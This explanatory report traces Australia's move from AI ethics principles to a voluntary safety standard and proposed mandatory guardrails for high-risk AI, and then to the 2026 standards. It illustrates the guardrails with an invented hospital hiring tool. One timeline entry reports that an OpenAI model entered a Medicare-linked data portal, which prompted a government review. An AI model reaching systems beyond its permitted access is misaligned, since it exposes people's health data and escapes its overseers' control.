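# Australia's debate over voluntary standards and mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI

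## What Australia has been choosing between since 2019

Australia has no general law on artificial intelligence. Since 2019 its federal government has tried several ways to make organisations careful with AI in settings where a mistake can seriously hurt someone, such as surgery or hiring. It began with voluntary ethics principles. In September 2024 it published a voluntary safety standard of ten practices, which it called guardrails, and proposed making nearly the same ten compulsory for high-risk uses. By December 2025 it had set the compulsory version aside "at this time" and chosen to rely on existing law. *From proposed mandatory guardrails to the National AI Plan* (Dogan Kosterit, 2026) attributes this reversal partly to industry's warnings about productivity and innovation.

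The government proposed compulsory rules again in 2026, but with different targets. In *AI in Australia's interests*, released on 15 July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised binding standards for large data centres, with legislation expected early in 2027. In November, he announced mandatory safeguards for AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Neither announcement revived the 2024 plan for ordinary high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications.

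### A hiring tool, and three ways to regulate it

In an invented example, an Australian hospital network receives more job applications than its recruiters can read, so it buys a tool that ranks applicants. The tool's Australian vendor took a general-purpose AI model from an overseas company, adapted it with past hiring records, and built software around it that reads and scores each application. Recruiters read the applications near the top of the ranking and rarely reach the rest. A nurse who spent several years caring for a relative applies four times and never gets an interview. Nobody involved knows that the tool marks applicants down for gaps in employment. More women than men have such gaps, so it marks down more women.

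Real tools have failed in much this way. *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), the Department of Industry, Science and Resources paper that proposed the mandatory guardrails, gave résumé screening as an example of harm that had already happened. It cited a hiring program that Amazon abandoned because it favoured men, and added that candidates see little of how such tools work, which makes the bias hard to find.

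A voluntary standard is advice. If it recommends testing a ranking tool for bias, a hospital network can skip the test and no regulator will fine it. The standard can still have some effect. For example, the hospital network could write it into its contract with the vendor, but only if it knows enough to ask.

An *ex ante* duty, which applies before harm occurs, would require the vendor or the hospital network to test the tool before it ranked anyone. A regulator could penalise them for failing to test even if the tool turned out to be fair. The 2024 proposal took this approach, placing obligations on whoever in the supply chain could best prevent the harm. The drawback is that every organisation with a high-risk tool must pay for the checks, including those whose tools would never have harmed anyone.

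Liability after harm relies on the injured person to bring a case. Discrimination law already applies to the hospital network's hiring, whether a person or a program sorts the applicants, so lawyers call it technology-neutral. In practice, though, the nurse would have to discover that a tool had ranked her, show that it had disadvantaged her in a way the law forbids, and work out whether the hospital network, the vendor or the overseas company should answer for it. The ADM+S Centre, a university research body that studies automated decision-making, raised this problem in its *Submission in response to the Discussion Paper on Safe and Responsible AI* (2023). It asked how the burden of proof and the responsibility should fall across "complex AI supply chains", and wanted unions and advocacy groups to have more ways to bring cases.

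Regulating before harm occurs and imposing liability afterwards overlap in practice. The prospect of a lawsuit gives a careful vendor a reason to test early, and some existing law already requires checks before sale. Medical devices, for instance, must satisfy a regulator before they can be sold in Australia, but hiring software faces no comparable check. Much of the disagreement since 2019 has been about whether such software needs new law or whether the threat of liability, perhaps with some guidance, is enough.

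### Developers, deployers and high-risk AI

Most of the vocabulary comes from the 2024 proposals paper. It defines an AI *model* as the mathematical core and an AI *system* as the model together with everything that makes it useful to people. In its example, the ChatGPT app is a system and GPT-4, which powered the app at the time, is a model. People can use or adapt a general-purpose AI model for a variety of purposes, either directly or inside other systems. In the hospital case, the overseas company makes a general-purpose model, and the ranking tool is a system. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

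A *developer* is any organisation or individual that designs, builds, trains, adapts or combines AI models and applications. Both the overseas company and the vendor are developers, because adapting somebody else's model is enough. A *deployer* is one that "supplies or uses an AI system to provide a product or service", including for internal purposes, so the hospital network is a deployer although it sells no AI. The word "supplies" arguably makes the vendor a deployer as well, so it might owe both sets of duties once duties attach to the roles. The nurse counts as an "end user", although she has never seen the tool, because the definition includes people whom a system affects.

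*High-risk AI* is harder to define. Broadly, it means AI whose use could seriously harm people, groups or society, but each law or proposal has its own test, so the same product can be high-risk under one and not under another. In 2023 the Australian Government suggested defining it by impacts that were "systemic, irreversible or perpetual", and gave surgical robots and self-driving cars as examples. The hiring tool doesn't fit that definition neatly, because a nurse it rejects can apply elsewhere, although the harm would begin to look systemic if every hospital in her city bought the same tool. The European Union's draft AI law instead listed high-risk uses, including recruitment.

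### The institutions

Five bodies recur throughout the debate.

- The Department of Industry, Science and Resources is the federal ministry that wrote the ethics principles and the 2024 proposals paper.
- The National AI Centre helps businesses adopt AI, and in January 2024 the government gave it the job of developing the voluntary standard with industry.
- The Productivity Commission is the government's independent adviser on economic policy, and it welcomed the decision to drop the mandatory guardrails.
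- The AI Safety Institute evaluates new AI capabilities and shares what it learns, as the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* describes, but it advises regulators and does not regulate anyone itself.
- The Office of AI, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*, coordinates government agencies as they design and legislate the 2026 standards.

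### From ethics principles to a case for binding rules

The first attempt was entirely voluntary. In 2019 the government took public comments, until 31 May, on a discussion paper titled CSIRO's *Artificial Intelligence ethics framework* after the national science agency behind it. On 7 November it published the result, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia’s AI Ethics Principles* (2019). There are eight. AI systems should:

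- benefit people, society and the environment
- respect human rights, diversity and individual autonomy
- be fair and avoid unfair discrimination
- protect privacy and keep data secure
- work reliably for their intended purpose
- be transparent enough that people know when AI significantly affects them
- be open to timely challenge by those they significantly affect
- have identifiable people who answer for their outcomes.

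Microsoft, Telstra, National Australia Bank, Commonwealth Bank and the software company Flamingo AI agreed to trial the principles, according to Global Government Forum's *Businesses to trial Australian government’s AI principles* (2019).

Several of the eight principles apply directly to the hospital case. Under the fairness principle, the tool should not discriminate unfairly against women, and under the contestability principle, the nurse should have a way to challenge her ranking. But the principles do not specify which test for bias to run, how often to repeat it or what score would count as a failure, and they carry no penalty. A more detailed voluntary document could fix the vagueness, but only a law could make compliance compulsory. The government eventually produced an answer to both problems.

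The Australian government reopened the question on 1 June 2023 with a discussion paper, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*. The law firm Sidley described the paper's purpose as finding gaps in the country's existing arrangements and possible ways to fill them (*Australian Government Commences Public Consultation on National Regulatory Framework*, 2023). The paper favoured a risk-based approach, in which obligations grow with the potential for harm. The National Law Review reported that, for AI with a lasting effect on people, such as AI used in hiring and staff evaluation, the paper considered frequent internal monitoring and training for the staff involved.

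The consultation ran until 4 August 2023 and drew more than 500 submissions, about a fifth of them from individuals. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources counted another 345 people at virtual town halls and over 200 at roundtables. The government published its response, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*, on 17 January 2024.

Almost every submitter wanted the government to act. They broadly agreed that voluntary commitments were not enough for systems capable of causing harm, and that low-risk uses should not be heavily regulated, but they disagreed about what the government should do. Industry groups preferred to amend existing laws or have regulators explain them. Submitters named at least ten legal frameworks that might need amending or explaining, from consumer law to copyright. Consumer groups and academics were more likely to want new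 legislation, perhaps a dedicated AI Act. The risk-based approach had consensus support in principle, but some submitters warned that companies assessing their own products would underestimate the risk, and others that nobody could reliably predict what a general-purpose model would do.

The government's central finding was that existing laws "do not adequately prevent AI-facilitated harms before they occur", and that the response after harm also needed work. Its main reasons were that AI's speed and scale make harms worse, and that some harms are difficult or impossible to reverse, so compensation comes too late to help much. It also noted that Australian applications can contain models developed overseas, as in the hospital network's case.

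The government based this finding on the submissions, work across its own agencies and international discussions such as the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. That is good evidence of what interested Australians wanted, but weaker evidence of how often existing law fails, because people chose whether to write a submission and most of them described risks rather than cases that had gone through a court. The document's wording is also inconsistent. Near the start, it states that existing laws "likely" do not prevent harm adequately, but the conclusions omit "likely". The government had accepted that there was a gap in the law but had not quite promised to fill it, because one passage describes the immediate task as considering "what" mandatory safeguards are appropriate and a later one describes it as considering "whether" they are.

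Businesses had complained that the many AI principles and frameworks were hard to navigate and that they needed practical actions, so the government planned for the National AI Centre to develop a voluntary standard. In response to calls for compulsory rules, it would consult on mandatory guardrails covering testing, transparency and accountability in high-risk settings. It also planned to consider voluntary labelling of AI-generated material and to appoint a temporary expert group.

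That group, the AI Expert Group, first met on 2 February 2024, and its term ran to 30 June. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *New artificial intelligence expert group* named twelve members, eight of them professors. The members included the computer scientist Toby Walsh, the former human rights commissioner Ed Santow and Terri Janke, an authority on Indigenous cultural and intellectual property. None was appointed to represent an employer group, a union or a large technology company. Ed Husic, then Minister for Industry and Science, said the group had the right skills "to steer the formation of mandatory guardrails". This went further than the wording of a few weeks earlier, which had left open whether there would be mandatory guardrails.

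Accounts differ on how much the group shaped the proposal. In the proposals paper, the department said the group had given advice and agreed that AI differs from other software in ways that call for a specific regulatory response. The ADM+S Centre's *Australian Government proposes ‘Mandatory Guardrails’ for High-Risk AI* (2024) said the group had led the proposal's development, though three of the centre's researchers were members. The government's position had hardened by September 2024, when the proposals paper called the current regulatory system "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI.

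### Turning points, September 2024 to November 2026

- **September 2024:** The Department of Industry, Science and Resources releases the Voluntary AI Safety Standard and the mandatory guardrails proposal, with comments on the proposal due by 4 October.
- **12 May 2025:** Husic's term as minister ends; Senator Tim Ayres succeeds him.
- **21 October 2025:** The Department of Industry, Science and Resources publishes the Guidance for AI Adoption, which condenses the earlier voluntary material into six practices.
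- **25 November 2025:** The government announces the AI Safety Institute, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert.
- **December 2025:** The National AI Plan relies on existing law in place of mandatory guardrails and, as IAPP reported, promises the institute A$29.9 million.
- **15 July 2026:** The Prime Minister of Australia announces the Australian AI Standards and sets up the Office of AI.
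- **20 July 2026:** The government names five consumer-safety priorities, including a digital duty of care, in MLex's *Australian government outlines AI consumer-safety priorities* (2026).
- **August 2026:** Parliament establishes a committee on AI, as noted in Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).
- **September 2026:** The government orders a rapid review after learning that an OpenAI model had entered a Medicare-linked data portal in June, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026).
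- **October 2026:** Consultation on the Australian AI Standards is under way by 6 October, according to International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026).
- **12 October 2026:** The parliamentary committee sends the Prime Minister its early advice, which Xinhua reported the next day.
- **10 November 2026:** Albanese announces an AI safety regulator for frontier AI developers and accepts all 18 of the rapid review's recommendations, Xinhua reported.
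- **24 November 2026:** News of the parliamentary committee's final report appears in Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

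## The ten guardrails and the voluntary standard

Any organisation may follow the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) for any AI system, whereas the mandatory proposal covered only high-risk AI and general-purpose models. The first nine guardrails have nearly identical headings in both lists. The tenth is about engaging with the people an AI system affects in the standard, but in the proposal it is a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the required duties.

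| Guardrail | What the organisation does | Main record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | Names who answers for AI, trains them and plans how to comply with the law | Policies, named owners, training records |
| 2. Risk management | Assesses the harms each system could do, adds controls and reassesses after changes | Risk and impact assessments |
| 3. Data and security | Protects the system and checks the quality and origin of its data | Data sources, usage rights, privacy measures |
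| 4. Testing and monitoring | Tests the system before use and watches it afterwards | Pass marks with reasons, test report, monitoring logs |
| 5. Human control | Puts a competent person in a position to intervene | Oversight requirements for each system |
| 6. Informing people | Tells people about AI decisions, AI interactions and AI-generated content | Disclosure method for each system |
| 7. Challenge | Gives affected people a way to complain or contest an outcome | Complaints process and reviews |
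| 8. Supply chain | Exchanges information with suppliers and customers | Contract terms, technical information, incident reports |
| 9. Record keeping | Keeps evidence that a third party could check | Inventory of AI systems |
| 10. Voluntary list: engagement | Finds out whom the system affects, what they need and whether it is biased | Stakeholder groups, evaluations of bias |
| 10. Mandatory list: conformity assessment | Checks compliance before deployment | Certificate |

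The department meant the lists to overlap. It told businesses that the standard "sets expectations for what future legislation may look like", and added notes to several guardrails explaining that the records might later be used in a conformity assessment. Parts of the standard are also worded like legislation. In the summary of guardrail 9, organisations "must maintain records", although there is no penalty for failing to do so.

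The proposal was stricter than the standard in some of its details. Organisations would have had to make their accountability processes public. The standard has "publish" in the heading of guardrail 1, but its detailed steps cover only documenting and communicating. Under guardrail 3 of the proposal, developers would have had to keep illegal material, such as child sexual abuse images, out of their training data. Under guardrail 9, anyone training a very large general-purpose model with potentially dangerous capabilities would have had to tell the government. The standard has no equivalent of this last duty, mainly because the department wrote the first version for deployers and left the more complex guidance for developers until later.

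The proposals paper described engagement with affected people as critical, and guardrail 2 would have required organisations to consider effects on people and community groups before using a system. But the proposal did not make engagement a separate duty with its own list of steps.

### The guardrails applied to the hiring tool

The hospital network's ranking tool, which marks down applicants for gaps in employment, would probably have come under the mandatory list as well as the voluntary one, because the Department of Industry, Science and Resources gave automated CV scanning as an example of high-risk AI. An attachment to the proposals paper divides the duties between developers (here the vendor and the overseas company) and deployers (here the hospital network).

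Under guardrail 1, the vendor and the hospital network would each name the people responsible for the tool, train them, and write down how they intend to comply with the law, including discrimination law. Leaders cannot delegate or outsource accountability under the standard, so the hospital network couldn't answer a complaint from the nurse by referring her to the vendor.

Under guardrail 2, each organisation would assess different risks. The overseas company would look for flaws built into its model, the vendor would look at the risks of ranking job applicants, and the hospital network would look at how its own recruiters use the ranking. The hospital network's assessment matters a lot because a biased ranking does limited damage if recruiters read every application, but much more if they stop near the top. The standard identifies this kind of over-reliance as a key risk that can change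 as people get used to a system. It also warns organisations not to let expected benefits obscure possible harms.

Guardrail 3 would require the vendor to check where the past hiring records it used to adapt the model came from, whether it had the right to use them, and whether they contained biases. If the managers who made those hiring decisions preferred unbroken careers, the tool could learn the same preference. Under the proposal, the hospital network would have this duty only for data it added itself, such as its own old personnel files. The standard is broader, since a deployer following it documents the data behind each system, even one that somebody else built.

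Guardrail 4 would probably help the nurse most. Under the standard, an organisation first sets acceptance criteria, pass marks tied to the harms it has identified. These must be specific, objective and verifiable, and the organisation records why it chose them. For instance, a hospital network might require the tool to shortlist women at no less than nine-tenths of the rate of equally qualified men. It then tests the tool on data that resembles its real applicants and was not used in training. The test report covers the methods, detailed results, causes of any failure and recommended fixes. The person accountable for the tool uses these results to decide whether to authorise it. Such a test could reveal that the tool ranks women lower, and the hospital network could then trace the cause to the employment gaps.

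This is far more specific than the 2019 ethics principles, but the organisation still sets its own pass mark. Neither list sets a minimum, so a vendor under time pressure could choose a low one. Comparing outcomes for men and women may also be difficult, because an employer may not have recorded applicants' gender.

Under the proposed guardrails, developers would test a system and deployers would monitor it. The voluntary standard is written for deployers and calls for them to do both, though they can ask the supplier for its test results. The extra test would be useful to the hospital network, because a tool that looks fair across the vendor's other customers might still treat nurses unfairly. The standard also calls for each organisation to decide whether a system is risky enough to need regular audits, and to record the decision. The team that developed the system should not lead the audit.

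Under guardrail 5, human control, the vendor would build the tool so that recruiters could understand and override a ranking, and the hospital network would train them to do so. Human control is still hard to ensure. Recruiters already choose whom to interview, but they never reach the nurse's application, so they have no chance to override its ranking. Reading a random sample of low-ranked applications would help, but neither list requires it.

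The nurse would learn about the tool through guardrail 6, which would require the hospital network to tell applicants that AI informs its decisions about them. The proposed guardrail 7 would let her complain, by requiring the network to have an internal process, a person responsible for handling complaints, and enough information about the tool to make a challenge meaningful. The attachment lists nothing for developers under guardrail 7, so the network would have to get answers from the vendor some other way. The standard advises deployers to agree with their suppliers on a process for contested outcomes.

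Under guardrail 8, the vendor would tell the hospital network about the tool's limitations, test results and known biases, and the hospital network would report faults and any unexpected bias to the vendor. Both lists allow developers to withhold commercially sensitive material. The overseas company would owe the vendor similar information. A small Australian vendor may have little power to get it just by asking, which is one practical argument for a legal duty.

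Guardrail 9 covers record-keeping. The hospital network's inventory would list the tool's purpose, accountable people, training and test data, acceptance criteria, test results, risks and the dates of any reviews. Under the proposal, the organisation would also have to give its records to the authorities on request.

The tenth guardrail on the voluntary list would have the hospital network talk to the people the tool affects. A nurse returning from years of caring for a relative might well have asked how the tool treats career breaks. The standard includes a similar case, invented by the department, in which a retailer considers a facial recognition system with 99% accuracy. About 300 people a day pass through the retailer's stores, so the system could misidentify three of them daily. The retailer's staff ask whether the accuracy is the same for everyone and learn that it falls to 95% for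 some racial groups. Because the case is fictional, it illustrates the guardrail's intention but is not evidence that consultation works.

Under the mandatory guardrails, the vendor would instead complete a conformity assessment before the tool went into use, and the hospital network might need a new one if it retrained the tool. A conformity assessment is better than consultation at catching a vendor that skipped its tests, though consultation can turn up a harm that nobody thought to test for.

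### How a voluntary standard can have force

The department wrote that the standard "does not seek to create new legal obligations". It could still affect organisations through contracts, existing law or commercial pressure. Government documents support some of these possibilities, but others rest only on arguments about what a court or a customer might do.

Purchasing contracts are the best documented. Every guardrail except the first includes advice on dealing with suppliers, which often involves writing the agreed terms into the contract. A court can then enforce those terms. For example, the hospital network could require the vendor to hand over its bias tests and reserve the right to end the contract if the vendor refused.

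It is unclear how many buyers follow this advice. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024* (2024), a survey of organisations using or adopting AI, found that only 18% had assessed vendors' claims about performance, while 69% had not and didn't plan to. The survey predates the standard, so it doesn't measure the advice's effect, but it suggests that few buyers routinely checked such claims beforehand.

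Government procurement is a weaker case. Governments buy a lot of software and could refuse to buy from companies that ignore the guardrails, but the standard itself contains no rule that suppliers must follow them to win public contracts. It does mention two policies on public-sector AI, the Policy for Responsible Use of AI in Government and the National Framework for the Assurance of Artificial Intelligence in Government.

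Company directors already have to act with due care and diligence, and the department wrote that they must sufficiently understand the risks of their organisation's AI and the laws that apply to it. A board could use the guardrails to organise that work. Adopting the standard doesn't necessarily satisfy the board's legal duty, nor does ignoring it necessarily breach that duty, and the department doesn't claim otherwise.

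A similar argument applies to reasonable care. In a negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm to someone it owed a duty of care. A claimant could cite the standard as evidence that the harm was foreseeable and that sensible precautions were well known. A defendant could use its risk assessments and test reports to show that it took those precautions, but the same records could hurt its case if they showed that it had found a problem and deployed the system anyway.

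This is plausible, but the standard gives no example of a court reasoning this way. It lists negligence among the laws that may apply to AI, but does not state that compliance would prove care. The case it describes is *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), in which an airline's chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. A Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and held that the airline had to take reasonable steps to keep its information accurate. The decision shows that ordinary law can apply to a company's AI, but the standard's account does not suggest that the tribunal relied on a voluntary AI standard.

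A company's publicity might also create an obligation. Australian consumer law prohibits misleading statements, including those about how AI systems perform. A vendor that advertised compliance with all ten guardrails but skipped the tests would take a legal risk that a competitor that made no such claim would not. This is also an inference from the general law.

The department aligned the guardrails with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and with the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The voluntary standard links its individual steps to these and other documents. A company that already follows one of them has therefore done some of the work needed to adopt the voluntary standard, and exporters may have to follow one anyway if foreign customers ask for it.

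The proposals paper also suggested that Australia might consider a law that lets companies show compliance by following a technical standard, as the European Union's AI Act does. No such law followed. The guidance in ISO/IEC 42001 is fairly high-level and mostly about process, so a company could have a well-run management system and still sell a biased hiring tool.

Perhaps the strongest incentive to adopt the voluntary standard in 2024 was the prospect of mandatory guardrails. The department told businesses that adopting the standard early would help them prepare for regulation. Nobody seems to have measured how many adopted it for that reason, but the incentive became much weaker in December 2025, when the government set the mandatory guardrails aside.

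### From ten guardrails to six practices

By then the National AI Centre had already updated the standard for the first time, publishing *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025) that October. The centre had started work on it in late 2024, and over 160 organisations took part in consultations on the detailed version, according to the centre's acknowledgements. Organisations with more AI experience told the centre that the ten guardrails were a useful framework for comparing their own procedures. Most of the others wanted something shorter and more practical, particularly for small businesses.

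The new guidance has six practices. Judging by their contents, they absorb the old guardrails as follows:

- Decide who is accountable (guardrail 1)
- Understand impacts and plan accordingly (guardrails 7 and 10)
- Measure and manage risks (guardrail 2)
- Share essential information (guardrails 6, 8 and 9)
- Test and monitor (guardrails 3 and 4)
- Maintain human control (guardrail 5)

The guidance has a short version, *Foundations*, for organisations that are new to AI, and a detailed one, *Implementation practices*, for specialists. The centre says the detailed version incorporates all the practices in the old standard. It seems to cover the same topics, but some of its instructions are less detailed. The standard called for a registry of acceptance criteria, with a justification for each, and listed what a test report should contain. The guidance calls for clear criteria and a record of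 the tests and their outcomes. It also omits the standard's separate boxes of advice on suppliers, although it still recommends that buyers request test results and put the necessary information in their contracts. The omission is a little surprising, since some of the organisations consulted had asked for more help with procurement.

The approach to risk also shifted slightly. The standard warned against letting benefits obscure harms. The guidance tells organisations to weigh the consequences of *not* deploying a system alongside its risks. This is reasonable, because a hospital that rejects a good diagnostic tool may be harming patients, but it gives a manager who already wants to deploy a system another argument for doing so.

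In other respects the detailed version goes further than the standard. It covers developers properly for the first time. Under it, companies that make general-purpose models should test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or chemical weapons, and disclose their sources of training data. Organisations should report serious incidents to regulators or the public within a reasonable time. The detailed version also includes steps for retiring a system safely, which the ten guardrails did not cover.

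The clearest loss is the link to future law. The standard was presented as preparation for legislation. The guidance instead gives four reasons to adopt it: earning trust, gaining AI's benefits while limiting its risks, building leaders' confidence, and navigating complicated rules. Its instructions for the inventory of AI systems still mention "future conformance assessments", but no longer connect them to mandatory guardrails.

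The advice the hospital network received would depend on which version it opened. *Foundations* describes a closely similar problem, a hiring tool that "could unfairly reject hundreds of qualified candidates before anyone notices". It advises buyers to ask the supplier for proof of proper testing, and to "consider" independent testing if the use needs extra attention. The National AI Centre's website currently directs organisations with high-risk uses to the detailed version. This only works if the organisation realises that its use is high-risk, and the hospital network might think it had bought ordinary office software.

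The guidance outlasted the change of direction in 2026. After the government announced standards for large data centres, the legal blog Sibenco wrote that it was still the country's principal guidance on responsible AI governance.

### How many organisations follow the practices

The main evidence on uptake is the Responsible AI Index, which the research firm Fifth Quadrant has published four times since 2021. The National AI Centre, which also wrote the guidance, sponsored the last two editions. The 2024 edition is based on a 15-minute online survey of 413 people who run or strongly influence AI strategy at their organisations. Fifth Quadrant recruited them through a commercial business panel. Their organisations all had at least 20 employees and were either using AI or introducing it.

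The survey lists practices, such as reviewing training data for bias. An organisation gets two points for each practice it has implemented and one for each it plans to implement. Fifth Quadrant groups the practices under five headings, including fairness and transparency, gives each heading equal weight, and converts the total to a score out of 100. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025) used the same method, with a longer list that matches the ten guardrails.

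| | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Survey dates | 11 March to 22 April 2024 | 2 April to 5 May 2025 |
| Respondents | 413 | 418 |
| Practices on the list | 38 | 45 |
| Average score | 44 | 43 |
| "Emerging" (0–24) | 16% | 17% |
| "Developing" (25–49) | 48% | 48% |
| "Implementing" (50–69) | 28% | 23% |
| "Leading" (70–100) | 8% | 12% |

The survey's main finding is that more organisations believe they use AI responsibly than have adopted the practices to do so. The National AI Centre reports that 78% of respondents agreed with statements about their ethical performance in AI but only 29% had implemented the relevant practices, figures it attributes to the 2025 edition. The Gradient Institute, a research body that helped write the guidance, cited another edition, in which 82% of businesses believed they practised responsible AI but fewer than 24% had concrete measures in place.

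The individual answers from 2024 are more informative than the averages. Three of the practices surveyed would matter to the nurse: about 35% of organisations had reviewed their data and algorithms for bias, 35% had told end users when they were dealing with AI or AI-generated content, and 31% had tested their models rigorously. For 2025, Fifth Quadrant's *Australia launches first national Responsible AI Self-Assessment Tool* (2025) reported that only 23% had fully implemented human oversight.

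The survey gives little sign that the standard changed typical behaviour in its first seven months. The average score fell by one point, which is too small a change to be meaningful. The typical number of practices in each group implies that the average organisation had implemented roughly 12 of 38 practices in 2024 and 14 of 45 in 2025, a little under a third both times. The "Leading" group grew from 8% to 12%, but even with random samples of this size, it is barely plausible that chance alone could produce that difference. The comparison is also rough, because the list of practices changed and the 2025 sample had a larger share of organisations new to AI. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show what would have happened without the standard.

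The scoring gives points for plans, so an organisation that planned to adopt every practice but had adopted none would score 50, enough to be classed as "Implementing". The labels therefore overstate what some organisations have done, and the counts of implemented practices are a better guide.

Self-reporting is a bigger problem. The respondents had a stake in their organisation's AI strategy, so they were partly assessing their own work. An executive who ticks "reviewed training data for bias" may have commissioned a thorough study or sat through a vendor's presentation, and the survey records both the same way. The overall score also doesn't show whether the practices cover an organisation's riskiest systems or only its chatbot. In the 2025 edition, about four in five "Emerging" organisations reported having implemented AI standards or guidelines, though they had adopted only four or five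 of the 45 practices on average. Either those standards require very little or the respondents overstated what they had done.

To learn more, someone would have to inspect the records organisations keep under guardrail 9 or test the systems directly. These records are meant for third parties to assess, but the standard doesn't appoint anyone to do so.

The newer data have similar limits. Fifth Quadrant turned the Index into an online self-assessment, and its *Most Australian AI has no safety net* reports that nearly 250 organisations had completed it. These organisations chose to take part, so they are probably more interested in responsible AI than most. The firm also surveys at least 400 small and medium businesses each month for the government, weighting the results by industry, state and size. The National AI Centre's *AI adoption insights* for December 2025 to February 2026 concluded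 from this survey that these businesses still need practical, accessible guidance. That was also the main request in the consultations that produced the six practices.

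## How an AI system would have been classed as high-risk

The hospital network and its vendor would have had to follow the mandatory guardrails only if the ranking tool counted as high-risk. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed two ways for AI to qualify. Under the first, an organisation would consider a system's intended and foreseeable uses and assess the possible harms against a set of principles. The second would cover general-purpose AI models, because nobody can foresee all their uses. *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024) called these approaches "context" and "capability".

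The department proposed to treat defence and national security uses separately. It also asked whether Australia should ban some uses outright, although Newcomb, Horder and colleagues (2024) noted in *Australian Government proposes package of AI reforms* that the department made no case for a ban.

The use-based test had a yes-or-no answer. The 2023 discussion paper had instead suggested three tiers, according to the law firm Mallesons' *Have your say on the regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Australia*. Impacts that were "limited, reversible or brief" would require a basic self-assessment, those that were "ongoing and difficult to reverse" would require a more thorough one, and the worst would require an assessment reviewed by outside experts. Without a middle tier, the position of the line mattered more, because all ten guardrails would apply to a system just above it and none to one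 just below. The department promised to tailor the guardrails to each system's risks, which softened this difference a little.

### The six principles

An organisation classifying a system would have had to consider six principles. Principles (a) to (e) each describe a risk of harm, and principle (f) is about how serious the harm would be.

| Principle | The department's wording | An example it gave |
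|---|---|---|
| (a) Rights | "an individual's rights recognised in Australian human rights law without justification", plus international obligations | Résumé software that discriminates against women |
| (b) Health and safety | "an individual's physical or mental health or safety" | A device that overestimated blood oxygen in patients with darker skin |
| (c) Legal position | "adverse legal effects, defamation or similarly significant effects on an individual" | Effects on access to housing or finance |
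| (d) Groups | "groups of individuals or collective rights of cultural groups" | Unequal outcomes for First Nations people |
| (e) Society | "the broader Australian economy, society, environment and rule of law" | Election deepfakes; poorly designed automated environmental approvals |
| (f) Severity | "severity and extent of those adverse impacts" | Disproportionate harm to particular communities |

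Principle (a) is hard to apply. Australia has no federal charter of rights, and its federal human rights laws mostly cover discrimination based on age, disability, race or sex. The department therefore added the rights in treaties such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The words "without justification" allow interference with a right if it serves a legitimate aim, is necessary to achieve that aim, and does more public good than individual harm. Courts find this balance difficult to judge, and the proposal left the judgement to any organisation that used AI.

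Principle (c) is also open-ended. The department conceded that "similarly significant" effects are harder to define than legal ones. Its examples were effects on access to health services and online recruiting "without human intervention".

Principle (f) would have largely determined which systems counted as high-risk, because almost any AI system carries some risk of harm under the other five. The department suggested considering who might be harmed, how many people and how badly, what the consequences would be, how likely the harm was, and how well any safeguards worked. It did not weight these factors or set a cut-off. Organisations were to consider all the principles "as a whole".

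### The hiring tool

The department largely settled whether a CV scanning service would be classed as high-risk by using as an example one that "makes a determination of an individual's suitability for a job".

The principles lead to the same answer. Because the tool disadvantages women, it risks unlawful discrimination under (a) and harm to a group under (d). Losing the chance of a job is arguably a significant effect under (c). Principle (b) adds little, and (e) matters only if many employers buy the same tool. Under (f), each rejection is a moderate harm, but the tool penalises every applicant with a gap, so the harm is likely and widespread.

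An assessor working for the vendor could still argue in good faith that the tool doesn't determine anything, because it sorts applications and a recruiter then decides whom to interview. Another assessor, who had watched the recruiters at work, would reply that they rarely reach the bottom of the ranking, so the ranking decided the nurse's application. The two disagree mainly about how far down the recruiters read, which the vendor may not know when it classifies the tool.

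In another of the department's workplace examples, an automated rostering system could be high-risk if, for instance, it ignored employees' caring duties. The department's example of software that fills in payroll forms from existing timesheets probably would not be high-risk.

### The spam filter

The 2023 discussion paper put spam filters in its lowest risk tier, and the 2024 principles also suggest that they are low-risk. A filter that hides a colleague's email causes a small harm, which the recipient can undo by checking the junk folder. Such errors may be common. If a hospital network received 50,000 legitimate emails a day and its filter wrongly hid one in a thousand, it would hide 50 a day. But even frequent harms can be trivial, and most assessors would end their assessment there without classing the filter as high-risk.

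A more cautious assessor would ask which mailboxes the filter protects. If one of them receives referrals from family doctors and nobody checks its junk folder, one of the 50 lost emails could be a referral for suspected cancer, which would be serious under principle (b). The first assessor could answer that the filter is meant to block junk, and that a hospital should have another way to confirm referrals. The test covers foreseeable uses as well as intended ones, but the principles don't specify how far an organisation must look for unusual consequences.

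The department wanted to leave low-risk AI alone, and asked for examples of harmless uses that the test might class as high-risk by mistake. But Mallesons' *AI regulation is coming to Australia* (2024) pointed out that the proposal had no mechanism for excluding them, such as an exemption for AI that performs only procedural tasks.

### The health chatbot

The 2023 discussion paper rated a chatbot as low-risk if it directed consumers to service options, and medium-risk if it directed people to essential or emergency services. Sidley noted that even a low-risk chatbot could become high-risk in a medical setting if its processes led to discrimination against vulnerable people.

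Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot that answers questions about symptoms. Principle (b) is the obvious concern, because the chatbot could tell someone having a heart attack to rest. If it gives worse answers to people with limited English, (a) and (d) apply too. It could also discourage someone from seeing a doctor, which might count under (c) as an effect on access to health services. Principle (e) probably adds little for a single chain.

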